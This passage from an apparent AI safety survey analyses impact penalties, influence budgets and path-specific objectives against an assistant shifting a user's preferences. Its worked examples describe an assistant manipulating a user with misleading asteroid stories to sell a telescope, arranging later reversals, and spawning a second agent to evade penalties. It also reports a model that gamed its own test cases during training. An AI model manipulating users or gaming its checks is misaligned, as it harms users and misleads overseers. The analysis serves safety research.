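If the initial-preference or natural-shift baseline is 4, the penalty stops only when Ana's preference returns to 4. Both baselines therefore reward the assistant for undoing its own tutoring. They also reward it for restoring her preference after it has manipulated her for a quick gain.

The two baselines differ when the assistant helps by preventing a change. Suppose an injury would have reduced Ana's interest in running from 4 to 1, and the assistant keeps it at 4 by finding her gentler routes. The initial-preference baseline is 4, so there is no deviation to undo. The natural-shift baseline falls to 1, so her continued interest counts as a deviation of 3 in every period, and the assistant gains by letting it lapse. The vase on the conveyor belt is also a case of preventing a change, so the success of the starting-state agents there doesn't show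 how they would do in tutoring, where the help creates the change.

### A penalty for each move

With a simple stepwise baseline, one without rollouts, the assistant gets a penalty when it changes Ana's interest and another if it changes her interest back. This reverses the order of the tutor's options. The tutor again earns a single reward of 10 and nothing for clicks.

| What the tutor does | Natural-shift, every period | At λ = 0.5 | Stepwise | At λ = 0.5 |
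|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps and leaves her interested | 10 − 15λ | 2.5 | 10 − 3λ | 8.5 |
| Helps, then discourages her in the second period | 10 − 3λ | 8.5 | 10 − 6λ | 7 |

Under the stepwise baseline, leaving her interested is better at every positive weight.

Now suppose the assistant earns clicks equal to Ana's interest in each period. Leaving her alone earns 20. Raising her interest permanently earns $35 - 3\lambda$, and raising it and then restoring it in the fifth period earns $32 - 6\lambda$. Restoring her interest loses clicks and adds a second penalty, so the assistant never benefits from reversal. But it benefits from lasting manipulation at any weight below 5, whereas a natural-shift penalty in every period removes that benefit at a weight of 1. Over $T$ periods, the assistant gains $3T$ clicks and incurs a single penalty of $3\lambda$, so it benefits from manipulation at any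 weight below $T$, which is 365 if it talks to Ana every day for a year.

The telescope sale brings a one-off gain of 10, which raises the five-period limit from 5 to about 8.3. At a weight of 2, the assistant sells Ana the telescope under either penalty. Under the natural-shift penalty it restores her after one period, while under the stepwise penalty it keeps her at 7 throughout, for a total of 39.

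A designer could raise the weight to 5 to stop the manipulation without the sale, but the tutor stops helping once the weight exceeds 10/3. Changing the baseline can't solve this as long as the penalty depends only on the path of Ana's preferences. Lasting manipulation and tutoring that leaves her interested both keep her at 7 for five periods, so they incur the same penalty. The manipulation brings in 15 extra points and the tutoring only 10, so any weight high enough to stop the manipulation also stops the tutoring.

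The limit of $T$ assumes that Ana's raised interest persists without further effort. If it fell back to 4 whenever the assistant did nothing, the assistant would have to raise it again in every period and incur $3\lambda$ each time. The limit would then be 1. If a fraction $f$ of the increase survives from each period to the next, a single push in the first period pays up to a weight of

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{T-1}.$$

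Over five periods, this is about 1.9 when half the increase survives each period and 5 when all of it does. The simple stepwise baseline is therefore most lenient toward the most durable manipulation. The assistant incurs a smaller penalty for changing Ana's convictions once than for repeatedly renewing a passing excitement, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

### Penalizing the predicted future

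Rollouts correct this by penalizing future deviation when the assistant acts. Suppose the designer sums the predicted deviation over all remaining periods. Raising Ana's interest in the first period then incurs an immediate penalty of $15\lambda$ for a gain of 15, so the limit falls to 1. It stays at 1 however long the interaction lasts, because the gain and the penalty grow at the same rate. Restoring her interest in the second period would incur a further penalty of $12\lambda$, since inaction would have kept it at 7 for four more periods.

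Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average of future differences instead of a sum, so the penalty for a permanent change of 3 is $3\lambda$ however long it lasts. For an assistant with no fixed end date that discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per period, the extra clicks add $3/(1-\gamma)$ to the total reward. Lasting manipulation therefore increases the assistant's net reward whenever $\lambda$ is below $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The average and the discounted sum differ only in scale, but a designer who switched from one to the other without rescaling the weight would be off by that same factor of 100.

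With the summed penalty and the telescope sale, lasting manipulation earns $45 - 15\lambda$ and stops being worthwhile at a weight of about 1.7. Restoring Ana's preferences later can't reduce the penalty, because the assistant has already incurred it for all five periods.

The assistant can get around this by arranging the restoration in advance. Suppose it excites Ana, sells her the telescope and, in the same step, schedules dull astronomy emails that will bring her back to 4 in the next period. The rollout predicts only one period at 7, so the total is $33 - 3\lambda$. At a weight of 2, the total is 27, the same as the assistant earned by manipulating and restoring her under the natural-shift baseline.

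The tutor has a similar incentive to make its help wear off. A lesson whose effect on Ana lasts one period earns $10 - 3\lambda$, while one that leaves her permanently interested earns $10 - 15\lambda$. A lesson too dull to interest her earns the full 10, and it also earns 10 under a natural-shift or simple stepwise baseline.

### Leaving the work to another program

An assistant can also hand the manipulation over to something else. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* considers an agent that creates a second agent with the same goal and then does nothing. Because the first agent is inactive from then on, the actual state always matches the stepwise baseline and it incurs no further penalty. The second agent can pursue the reward almost without restriction. For example, an assistant might start an automatic feed that sends Ana asteroid stories every day, then do nothing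 itself.

One reply below the post treats this as a delayed effect, which rollouts should catch. Rollouts predict what happens if the agent creates the second agent and then does nothing, and compare that with what happens if it does nothing from the start. The second agent's later actions appear only in the first prediction. A counterargument in the same discussion is that a penalty at the moment of creation may still not be enough. The designer sets the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do something useful. If the second agent controls its effects very finely, creating it could incur a smaller penalty than almost any safe way of doing the task.

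The discussion also notes that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the second agent does. For Ana, this brings back the incentive for reversal. A feed programmed to excite her, sell her a telescope and calm her down again would have a small predicted deviation.

This trick doesn't work against a natural-shift baseline. Nothing the assistant builds can change what Ana would have wanted without the assistant, and her actual interest counts the same no matter who changed it. According to the post, the same is true of inaction baselines in general, provided that the penalty measures the state of the world and not the agent's own abilities.

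### Acting through people

An assistant's influence may also reach Ana through other people. Suppose she tells a friend about her lessons, and the friend invites her to a stargazing party that raises her interest from 7 to 9 for the last three periods. The friend would not have invited her without the lessons, so under a natural-shift baseline the party adds 2 to the deviation in each of those periods. The assistant can avoid a penalty of $6\lambda$ by preventing the invitation. AI safety researchers call an agent clingy if it holds back other people's effects on the world as well as its own.

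One way to avoid clinginess is to exempt people's reactions from the penalty, so that the agent answers only for what it does itself. But the agent can then avoid the penalty by getting people to act for it. For example, instead of ordering a telescope for Ana, it could persuade her friend to order one. It could also threaten people. A designer would need to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something after which they decide to break it. This seems hard to do without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

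A preference-shift penalty cannot include this exemption. Ana's new interest is a reaction to what the assistant showed her, so exempting reactions would exempt nearly everything the penalty is meant to cover. The designer has to count at least Ana's own reactions and accept some risk of clinginess.

That risk may be smaller than it looks for a friend whose plans the assistant never affected. Holding people in place is a large effect too, so the penalty might lead an agent to avoid undue influence instead. This reasoning doesn't apply to the friend who responded to the lessons, because stopping the invitation brings Ana closer to the natural-shift baseline and so lowers the penalty.

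Under a trade-off proposed in the same debate, stepwise baselines would avoid offsetting but fail to prevent manipulation, while inaction baselines would prevent manipulation but fail to avoid offsetting. The calculations for Ana support the claim about stepwise baselines as long as the baseline has no rollouts. The claim about inaction baselines is too favorable, because the natural-shift baseline permits brief manipulation up to a penalty weight of about 4.3 when there is a telescope to sell.

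Rollouts move the problem of clinginess earlier. If the assistant predicts the party, it incurs a penalty of $21\lambda$ for the lesson instead of $15\lambda$. It then has no reason to interfere with the friend after the lesson, but it does have a reason beforehand to choose a lesson that will provoke fewer reactions. For instance, it might suggest that Ana keep her new hobby to herself.

### An idea that takes effect later

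The proposed trade-off is easiest to test on delayed influence. Suppose the assistant misleadingly tells Ana in the first period that an asteroid may strike during her lifetime. She thinks little of it until the third period, when her interest rises to 7 and stays there. The assistant does nothing after the first remark and gets 29 clicks in total, compared with 20 if it had left her alone.

A simple stepwise baseline never penalizes this manipulation, because in the first period Ana is at 4 with or without the remark, and by the third period doing nothing would also leave her at 7. The manipulation therefore increases net reward at every penalty weight.

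Under a natural-shift baseline, manipulation scores $29 - 9\lambda$, so it stops being advantageous when the weight $\lambda$ reaches 1. Above that weight, an assistant that had already made the remark would also gain by dispelling the idea in the second period, before it took effect. With rollouts and a summed penalty, the assistant incurs the same $9\lambda$ in the first period, but then has no reason to correct itself. If it realized in the second period that the remark was going to frighten Ana, correcting it would incur another $9\lambda$, much as a stepwise agent incurs a second penalty for closing the open door.

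The two methods rely on different predictions. Rollouts must predict how the remark will affect Ana, and one that covers only a single period would miss the effect. The natural-shift baseline can detect the change when it appears, but it needs an estimate of what Ana would want if she had never used the assistant. That estimate probably becomes less reliable the longer she has used it.

Conversation raises a further difficulty for the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A similar problem arises when an assistant explains asteroids to Ana over several messages. After a message about the damage an impact could do, silence would leave her frightened. The next message, about how unlikely an impact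 is, calms her and so incurs a penalty, because the baseline is now that she stays frightened. The designer could treat the whole explanation as one action, which solves this case but leaves open how much of a conversation should count as one action.

### Gaining by changing the comparison

In the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong objects that a stepwise penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent, so it would give up some reward now to restrict its later choices. Someone who controlled its surroundings could exploit this to take reward from it without giving anything in return.

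In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and incurs a penalty whenever a move changes how well it could pursue a different goal, reaching a red button. It can walk 8 steps to the blue button with a higher penalty or 46 steps with a lower one. If it can also block its own southward movement for a while, it does better to incur one penalty for the block and then take the short route without further penalty. Reaching the red button was never the robot's goal, so the block only changes what it could have done.

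One answer is that starting-state and inaction baselines can create the problem too, so it isn't specific to the stepwise baseline. Another is that the problem arises because the model of the robot's surroundings leaves out the ability to block movements. If the model includes the block as part of the state, the robot's choices become consistent, but its penalty still depends on whether it has blocked itself, which a designer wouldn't want. Some self-restriction may even be welcome if it keeps an agent from gaining abilities it doesn't need.

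Armstrong's example matters less for a penalty on Ana's preferences, because the robot's penalty depends on what the robot could do, while Ana's interest in astronomy is the same whether or not the assistant has barred itself from discussing it next week. The assistant can still gain by changing what happens when it does nothing, as it does with the scheduled emails and the automatic feed.

A different default might also help. In the same comments on Vika's post, TurnTrout suggests training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen and using it in place of inaction. For Ana, this could be an ordinary tutor whose lessons would raise her interest to 7. The assistant would then incur a penalty for teaching so dully that she stayed at 4, but not for increasing her interest to 7. No inaction baseline gives that result. However, the assistant would also avoid a penalty if it skipped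 the lessons and brought her to 7 with killer asteroids.

### Mixed designs

A designer might simply add the two penalties, with weight $\lambda$ on the natural-shift deviation in every period and weight $\sigma$ on each stepwise change. Discouraging Ana in the second period would then save the tutor $12\lambda$ and cost it $3\sigma$, so it leaves her interest alone if

$$\sigma > 4\lambda.$$

With more periods remaining, $\sigma$ has to be larger. A stepwise penalty that large also deters corrections Ana would welcome, such as undoing the effect of mentioning a $2,000 telescope before she chose her own.

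Restarting the inaction baseline at each reward, as Vika suggests, can protect the interest Ana gained from tutoring. If the designer applies the first period's penalty, gives the tutor its 10 points and restarts the baseline at 7, the tutor earns $10 - 3\lambda$ by leaving Ana interested. Discouraging her in the second period would create a deviation of 3 for four periods and reduce the total to $10 - 15\lambda$.

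In a comment, Vika clarifies that the baseline follows what would happen if the agent did nothing from the rewarded state onward, rather than staying fixed at that state. This matters because people keep changing after a lesson. If Ana is still at 4 when the tutor receives its reward and grows fond of astronomy over the next few weeks, a fixed baseline of 4 would reward the tutor for discouraging her. A baseline that continues from the lesson would rise with her interest.

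But the commission on a telescope is also a reward. It comes when the asteroid stories have raised Ana to 7, and the restart makes 7 the new baseline. The penalty would then apply to restoring her but not to leaving her manipulated. An idea planted before the restart could likewise become part of the baseline before it takes effect. Vika's design therefore keeps rollouts at each restart and at the end of the interaction. Even with rollouts, a restart protects any change that accompanies a reward, so the designer has to reward only outcomes worth protecting.

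### Influence budgets

Kanwal and Tran replace the penalty with a budget $B$ for total influence and a cap on influence at any one time. They measure influence at time $t$ as the divergence between the assistant's policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

Influence costs the assistant nothing within these limits.

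Such a budget can force the tutor to undo its help. The earlier budget of 6 allows Ana two periods at 7, after which the tutor must bring her back to 4, unless it kept her interest from rising so far. An interest 3 points above the baseline uses up a budget of $B$ after $B/3$ periods. With a budget of 300, a lifelong hobby at that level would have to end after 100 periods. Help and manipulation also count against the same budget, so an assistant rewarded for clicks has a reason to use all of it on whichever brings more clicks.

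Since the cap doesn't limit the speed of change, a designer might instead limit how far Ana's interest moves from one period to the next. A limit of one point per period would make the manipulation more gradual but no less profitable. Her interest could still move through 5, 6, 6, 5 and 4, which uses exactly the budget of 6 and earns 26 clicks, as much as two periods at 7 and three at 4.

The divergence compares expected preference states, so opposite shifts cancel out. If the assistant tosses a coin and moves Ana's preference state to either 7 or 1, the divergence from a baseline of 4 is zero. Representing preferences as probabilities doesn't prevent this. If the assistant moves Ana's probability of choosing an astronomy article from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1 on a coin toss, the average is still 0.5.

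If Ana's clicks equaled her interest, the assistant would gain nothing from the coin toss, since her average interest stays at 4. It would gain if her clicks rose more steeply at high levels of interest. For example, if her clicks were her interest squared divided by 4, she would click 4 times per period at an interest of 4, but 6.25 times on average after the toss. The same strategy might work with political views if people at both extremes click more than people in the middle. A recommender could then polarize its users without using any of its budget.

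Averaging the distances instead of the states would count the coin toss as a deviation of 3. But it can also count chance variation in people's preferences as a deviation. If Ana's interest would naturally end up at 3 or 5 with equal probability, two independent predictions differ by 1 on average even when the assistant does nothing. The designer could avoid this by comparing the distribution of possible preference states under each policy. One way is to use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. It is 3 for the coin toss and 0 when the assistant has no effect.

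Kanwal and Tran propose another constraint that does distinguish some manipulation from tutoring. Under it, the assistant must not increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Stories that exaggerate the danger from asteroids would break this rule, but accurate lessons that produced the same interest would not. The rule would also stop the assistant from confusing Ana about the planets to reduce her interest, though the assistant could still bore her. The rule doesn't cover moral disagreement, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

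They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Helping that person change course would use up the budget, even at the person's own request.

### The baselines compared

In the table, the initial-preference and natural-shift penalties apply in every period. If they applied only to the final state, both would reward reversal even without a one-off gain.

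| Baseline or design | Rewards reversal? | Rewards undoing help? | Penalizes lasting manipulation? | Penalizes delayed influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-preference | Yes, after a short-lived gain | Yes, if the help caused a change | In every period | When it takes effect |
| Natural-shift | Yes, after a short-lived gain | Yes, even if the help prevented a change | In every period | When it takes effect |
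| Stepwise, no rollouts | No | No | Once | No |
| Stepwise, summed rollouts | Only if arranged in advance | Only if arranged in advance | In advance, for its predicted duration | In advance, if predicted |
| Inaction baseline restarted at each reward | Only before a restart | Only before a restart | Until a restart, plus predicted effects | If it appears before a restart or rollouts predict it |
| Influence budget | Can force it when the budget runs low | Can force it when the budget runs low | No penalty within the limits, forbidden beyond them | Uses the budget when it takes effect |

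## Objectives that give no credit for changing preferences

All of these designs either penalize the assistant when Ana's preferences depart from a baseline or limit how far they may depart, so the assistant has an incentive to influence where her preferences end up. Carey (2024) observes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that impact penalties generally work this way. A system penalized for its effect on a variable has an incentive to control that variable.

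A designer can instead try to remove the assistant's incentive to change Ana's preferences. The assistant still earns a reward for clicks, but the designer calculates the clicks as if her preferences had developed by default. Neither exciting her about asteroids nor calming her down then earns extra reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective, because it counts an action's effects along some causal paths but not others.

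### The path from action to reward

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into a delicate part, here Ana's preferences, and a robust part, which is everything else, such as whether she has a subscription. They then draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and special nodes mark the system's decision and its reward.

The diagram helps to detect an *instrumental control incentive*, which a system has over a variable if it can change its reward by way of that variable. Let $U$ be the total reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $Z_a$ the course Ana's preferences would have taken under some other action $a$. The incentive exists if

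$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_a}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

where $U_{Z_a}$ is the reward when preferences follow that other course and the action otherwise has its usual effects. In the five-period example, the best policy without a penalty raises Ana's interest to 7 and earns 35 clicks. If her interest followed the course it takes when the assistant leaves her alone, the same policy would earn 20. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the test by imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through the variable in question and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to the reward.

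Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a control incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. A system that would gain from a change in the variable therefore has no control incentive if it can't influence the variable. Their example is a chess program that would gain if its opponent resigned at once but has no move that brings this about. For the assistant that earns clicks, the path runs from the articles it shows, through Ana's interest, to her clicks. For the penalized tutor, it runs from the lessons, through her interest, to the penalty. The presence of a path shows only that an incentive could exist, not how strong it would be.

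### Cutting the path in the calculation

The assistant can't show Ana articles without some chance of affecting her, so the designer can't remove the arrow from articles to interest in the real world. The designer removes it from the calculation of the reward instead. For each action $a$ the assistant might take, the designer predicts how the robust state $s$ would develop after that action, but fills in the preferences that a default action would have led to, written $\bar z$. In simplified form, the assistant then maximizes

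$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \geq 0} r\big(s_{t+k}(a),\, \bar z_{t+k}\big)\right].$$

Suppose Ana's interest stays where it is by default. She buys a telescope only if her interest is at 7, and the sale carries a commission of 10. In the first period, the assistant's options compare as follows, with and without that commission.

| What the assistant does | Actual reward | Actual reward with the telescope | Reward the objective counts, in both cases |
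|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves Ana at 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeps her at 7 throughout | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Raises her to 7 and restores her in the fifth period | 32 | 42 | 20 |

The commission doesn't count toward the objective, even if it is 1,000, because a person whose interest is at 4 doesn't buy the telescope. A penalty would have to be set large enough to outweigh whatever the assistant could gain by manipulating Ana, but this objective has no such weight to set.

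The options now tie, so the assistant chooses between them on other grounds, such as how well its articles suit Ana as she is. The tutor gets its 10 points whether or not it later discourages its student. If discouraging her takes any effort, the tutor does better to leave her new interest alone. It also has no reason to protect that interest or to make the lesson lively, since a dull lesson earns the same 10 points.

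Farquhar and colleagues also cut the arrows that lead from the rest of the world to the person's preferences. Some stepwise penalties let an assistant start an automatic feed that would excite Ana on the assistant's behalf. Under a path-specific objective, the assistant gains nothing from her excitement, whoever or whatever causes it. It therefore also gains nothing from exciting her by persuading her friend to invite her to a stargazing party. The friend's own preferences are protected in this way only if the designer treats them as delicate too.

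### Where the default preferences come from

Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to set $\bar z$. They prefer a *policy baseline*, which uses the preferences that would develop if a trusted policy, such as random recommendations, took over from now on. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. A *state baseline* instead applies a rule for how preferences tend to change by themselves. The crudest option is a *fixed state*, which assumes that preferences stay as they are. *Frozen preference models*, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) proposed for recommenders, use a fixed state. The designer learns a model of what a person likes, stops updating it, and uses it to reward the system.

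In the formal definitions, all three objectives start from the present state, which removes the motive to restore an earlier one. Suppose Ana's interest is at 7 at the start of the second period, for whatever reason. With her state held fixed, the assistant counts 4 × 7 = 28 clicks for the remaining periods whether it leaves her alone or brings her back to 4. A natural-shift penalty would still compare her with the 4 she would have been at without the assistant.

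If the designer freezes the model once and never refreshes it, the objective loses this property. The system then pursues the initial-reward objective, under which it converted Bob back to conspiracy theories he had given up. Refreshing the model can also restore the incentive to manipulate. If the assistant collects its reward from whatever model is current, and the designer refreshes the model at the start of the second period, then raising Ana's interest in the first period earns 4 + 4 × 7 = 32 instead of 20. To prevent this, the calculation for each decision has to use the default for all later periods, even though the next decision will start from the state at that time.

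Farquhar and colleagues find a related fault in an earlier method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, who moved recommenders between groups of users so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. The method weakened the incentive but did not remove it, because each recommender returned to the same users after a fixed number of steps.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues show how such an agent behaves with an example in which the agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The ice cream will melt if the agent takes the long route. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can barge the person into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

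| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. To judge the result, the researchers also used a score that subtracts 11 for barging, which the agent never sees, and by that score it gets −1. (A designer could simply add that penalty here. The example stands in for cases in which nobody knows how to write it.)

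The agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. It gets no credit for barging and then taking the short way, so it goes the long way and gets 1 on both scores.

The researchers then gave this agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by accident. After an accident, it calculated its next moves with the person already in the river, and it took the short way. It averaged 1.43 in ordinary reward, more than the agent that never acted at random, and 0.9 on the corrected score. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. Once an accident has happened, the corrected score is −1 if the agent takes the short way and −10 if it takes the long way, and the person is in the water either way.

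This reasoning is harder to accept if the agent could pull the person out of the river. The agent would have no reason to do so, because the calculation takes the person's position as given. Likewise, an assistant that had accidentally excited Ana could go on to sell her a telescope, and would gain nothing by first correcting what it had told her about asteroids.

### The recommendation experiment

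Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated users, in an environment designed by Krueger and colleagues with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a recommender sees some users and picks an article for each, receiving a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal, and so more likely to return. Whether or not they click, users become more interested in the type of article the recommender shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may gain users' loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change what they like.

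The recommenders were small neural networks that learned from each click over 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This copying creates the incentive to shift preferences, even though no network plans ahead, because networks whose users have become loyal and predictable score well and are copied. The researchers therefore applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which networks to copy. They tried all three defaults, using random recommendations as the trusted policy.

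Preferences drifted less with each of the three objectives than with the ordinary score, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy fell very little, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' method of moving recommenders between users also reduced drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate and increased drift.

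Users' preferences still drifted under every method. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them, since users grew fonder of whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, so it causes more drift than a random one, whether or not it gains from that drift.

The fixed-state version is weaker evidence than the other two for the effect of removing the incentive. In that version, the researchers used the preferences users had at the start of training instead of their current ones. A network then scores well if its articles suit users' original tastes. Because users come to like what they see, those articles may also move them back toward those tastes, which may explain some of the reduced drift.

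### Effects that carry no charge

The experiment shows that without the penalty, nothing discourages an assistant from changing a user's interests as a side effect. Suppose that Ana, at her usual interest of 4, would open a sober guide to the planets 50% of the time and a story about killer asteroids 60% of the time. Each asteroid story also raises her interest by half a point. An assistant with a path-specific objective chooses the asteroid story because Ana, at her current interest, is more likely to open it. After six of these stories, her interest is 7. The assistant started each decision from her interest at that time, so it was not penalized for any of the six increases. A penalty with even a simple stepwise baseline would have counted each one.

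Carey introduces the term *impact incentive* for this kind of case. A system has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than some set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The movement can help the system or be a side effect. In the diagram, both the variable and the reward must lie downstream of the decision, but the path to the reward need not run through the variable. With the asteroid stories, the assistant has an impact incentive on Ana's interest but no control incentive.

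*Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, says that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence." A system penalized for changing preferences may therefore stop someone from developing new interests, while a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to do so. But a path-specific objective does nothing about echo chambers, in which a person's tastes and the recommendations that match them keep narrowing each other.

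Carey would choose between a path-specific objective and a penalty according to what the designer fears. If the designer fears that a recommender will deliberately alter people's preferences, a path-specific objective removes the incentive to do so and still lets people discover new interests. A designer who fears that politically motivated creators will draw users into extremism may want the recommender to suppress those creators' content. A penalty gives it an incentive to do that, provided the designer has a clear idea of where preferences ought to be.

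Ward and colleagues warn that combining the two would bring back some of the bad incentives, and Ana's case shows which ones. Suppose the designer counts clicks with default preferences and also subtracts a natural-shift penalty in every period. Raising Ana's interest permanently is worth $20 - 15\lambda$ and raising it until the fifth period is worth $20 - 12\lambda$, so leaving her alone is best at any positive weight, with or without the telescope. The combined objective no longer rewards manipulating her and then steering her back.

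But the assistant again has a reason to undo its help. If a lesson has raised her interest to 7, discouraging her in the second period reduces the penalty by $12\lambda$. Under the penalty alone, the assistant had no reason to do this at weights below 1, because it would have lost more from her extra clicks than it gained from the lower penalty. In the combined objective, those clicks no longer depend on what the assistant does to her interest, so it gains from discouraging her at any positive weight.

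### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a more serious difficulty in 2021. A system can still influence a variable it has no incentive to control, and that influence need not look accidental. In Farquhar and colleagues' summary, a system may systematically influence a delicate variable that shares information with its reward.

Suppose the asteroid stories raise Ana's interest from 4 to 7 and also teach her a lot about asteroids. The designer treats interest as delicate and knowledge as robust, so the calculation uses the knowledge she would actually have and an interest of 4. The assistant has to predict how often such a person clicks, but its data contains no one like this, because every user who learned about asteroids also became more interested. Two rules fit the data equally well. Clicks may equal interest, or they may be 4 for people who know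 little about asteroids and 7 for people who know a lot. The substitution works if the assistant learns the first rule. If it learns the second, replacing her interest changes nothing, so it still predicts 35 clicks with the stories and 20 without them, and it behaves exactly as if it were trying to raise her interest.

More data helps only if it includes people who know about asteroids and don't care about them. Such people may be unusual in other ways, so their clicks could be a poor guide to Ana's. The designer could also fill in default values for her knowledge. Treating a variable this way closes off one way the assistant might influence her, but it also removes a reason to serve her well, since an assistant that gets no credit for what Ana learns has no reason to teach her.

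Researchers who use the diagrams can reply that a control incentive describes only influence used as a means to reward, so its absence doesn't mean that a variable is safe. They added the word "instrumental" to the name after the 2020 paper, which makes this clearer. Impact incentives cover the influence that control incentives leave out, but detecting an impact incentive doesn't remove it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this difficulty is real and that it applies to the earlier methods theirs generalizes. They leave for future work the study of side effects that a reward encourages.

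Even the finding that there is no control incentive depends on how one draws the diagram. Carey considers a system that learns to predict the total reward each action will lead to and then picks the action with the highest prediction. The system has an incentive to control its future surroundings if all of it is treated as the agent. If only the part that picks the action is the agent, those surroundings become a side effect and the incentive disappears, although the system behaves the same way. A designer could pass the test by redrawing the diagram without changing the assistant's behavior.

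### What the designer has to supply

The method requires designers to separate preferences from everything else, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Their experiment counted loyalty as robust, so the objective gave credit for increasing it. But a person may return to a service out of habit or dependence as well as satisfaction, and such an objective rewards all three. The objective for Ana's tutor has to reward changes in what she knows but not in what she enjoys, although the two develop together.

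It also requires the clicks Ana would make if she had her default preferences after the assistant had done something else. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure these clicks without further assumptions, because nobody can observe both courses of events in the same person. A simulation can compute them. For real users, Carey points to the method that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022 to infer preferences from people's choices, but that method relies on its own assumptions. Ward and colleagues say that scaling it up from a toy environment to real systems still has to be done.

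The designer has to trust the default. It also must not depend on the action under consideration, or the objective will again give credit for changing preferences. Suppose the default forecasts that Ana's interest will rise to 7 when it would really stay at 4. The assistant then picks articles for someone more enthusiastic than she is, but it has no reason to push her to 7, as it would if a penalty used the same forecast as its baseline. If people grow fond of what they see, those articles may still make the forecast come true.

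The most demanding requirement is what Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate state do it little harm. They compare it to a safeguard that makes users type out a full command to delete their files, which prevents accidental deletion but not deliberate deletion. Path-specific objectives suit preferences that are similarly hard to damage by accident and easy to damage on purpose. One example can show that preferences are unstable, as the random recommender did for the simulated users, but no one knows how to prove that they are stable. Farquhar and colleagues think political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and others try to influence them in many directions. That argument seems weaker when an assistant selects most of what a person reads.

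### Tests on language models

Ward and colleagues left practical tests of path-specific objectives to further work, and there appears to be no published test of one that protects a person's preferences from a language model. The closest experiment uses a less selective method. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system only on the reward for its current step, so it gains nothing from later consequences, whether or not they come about through a person's preferences. To keep the system useful on longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to turn out well.

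In one MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for correct test cases but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training over both steps, the model learned to write test cases that all had the same answer, which made the second step trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, good tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better. The ordinarily trained model had used its first step to change how its second would be judged, much as an assistant might change Ana's tastes before offering her more articles.

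The method would stop an assistant from exciting Ana today to get her clicks next week, but not from making a telescope sale it can complete in a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that it also can't prevent flattery within a single reply. They prove that the system keeps an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, which includes manipulating Ana's judgment if she is that person.

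The overseer also has to judge actions without seeing how they turned out. If the overseer approved of last week's asteroid stories because Ana clicked more afterwards, those later clicks would become part of the reward again. Everitt and colleagues describe the same effect in a common design where one part of a system chooses actions and another scores them. The chooser responds only to the scores, but because the scorer learns to predict actual rewards, the chooser behaves as if it were trying to control what happens next.

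An overseer could also reintroduce the incentive to undo help. If the overseer dislikes Ana's new hobby and approves of lessons that dampen it, the assistant will learn to give those lessons. Under this method, the overseer, rather than the reward formula, determines which changes in a person count as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, because a system trained this way also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

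## Whether a changed mind can be restored and whether tests would notice

The examples of Ana assume that an assistant can return her interest to exactly 4. An agent can put a vase back on a conveyor belt, but a person may remember what changed their mind. Experiments in which AI systems persuade people, and sometimes correct them afterwards, give some idea of how far people return to where they started. The results differ for beliefs (what a person takes to be true), attitudes (views for or against something), choices (such as giving money) and deeper preferences (standards applied across many cases, such as moral principles). None of these experiments involved a preference-shift penalty.

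### How long induced shifts last

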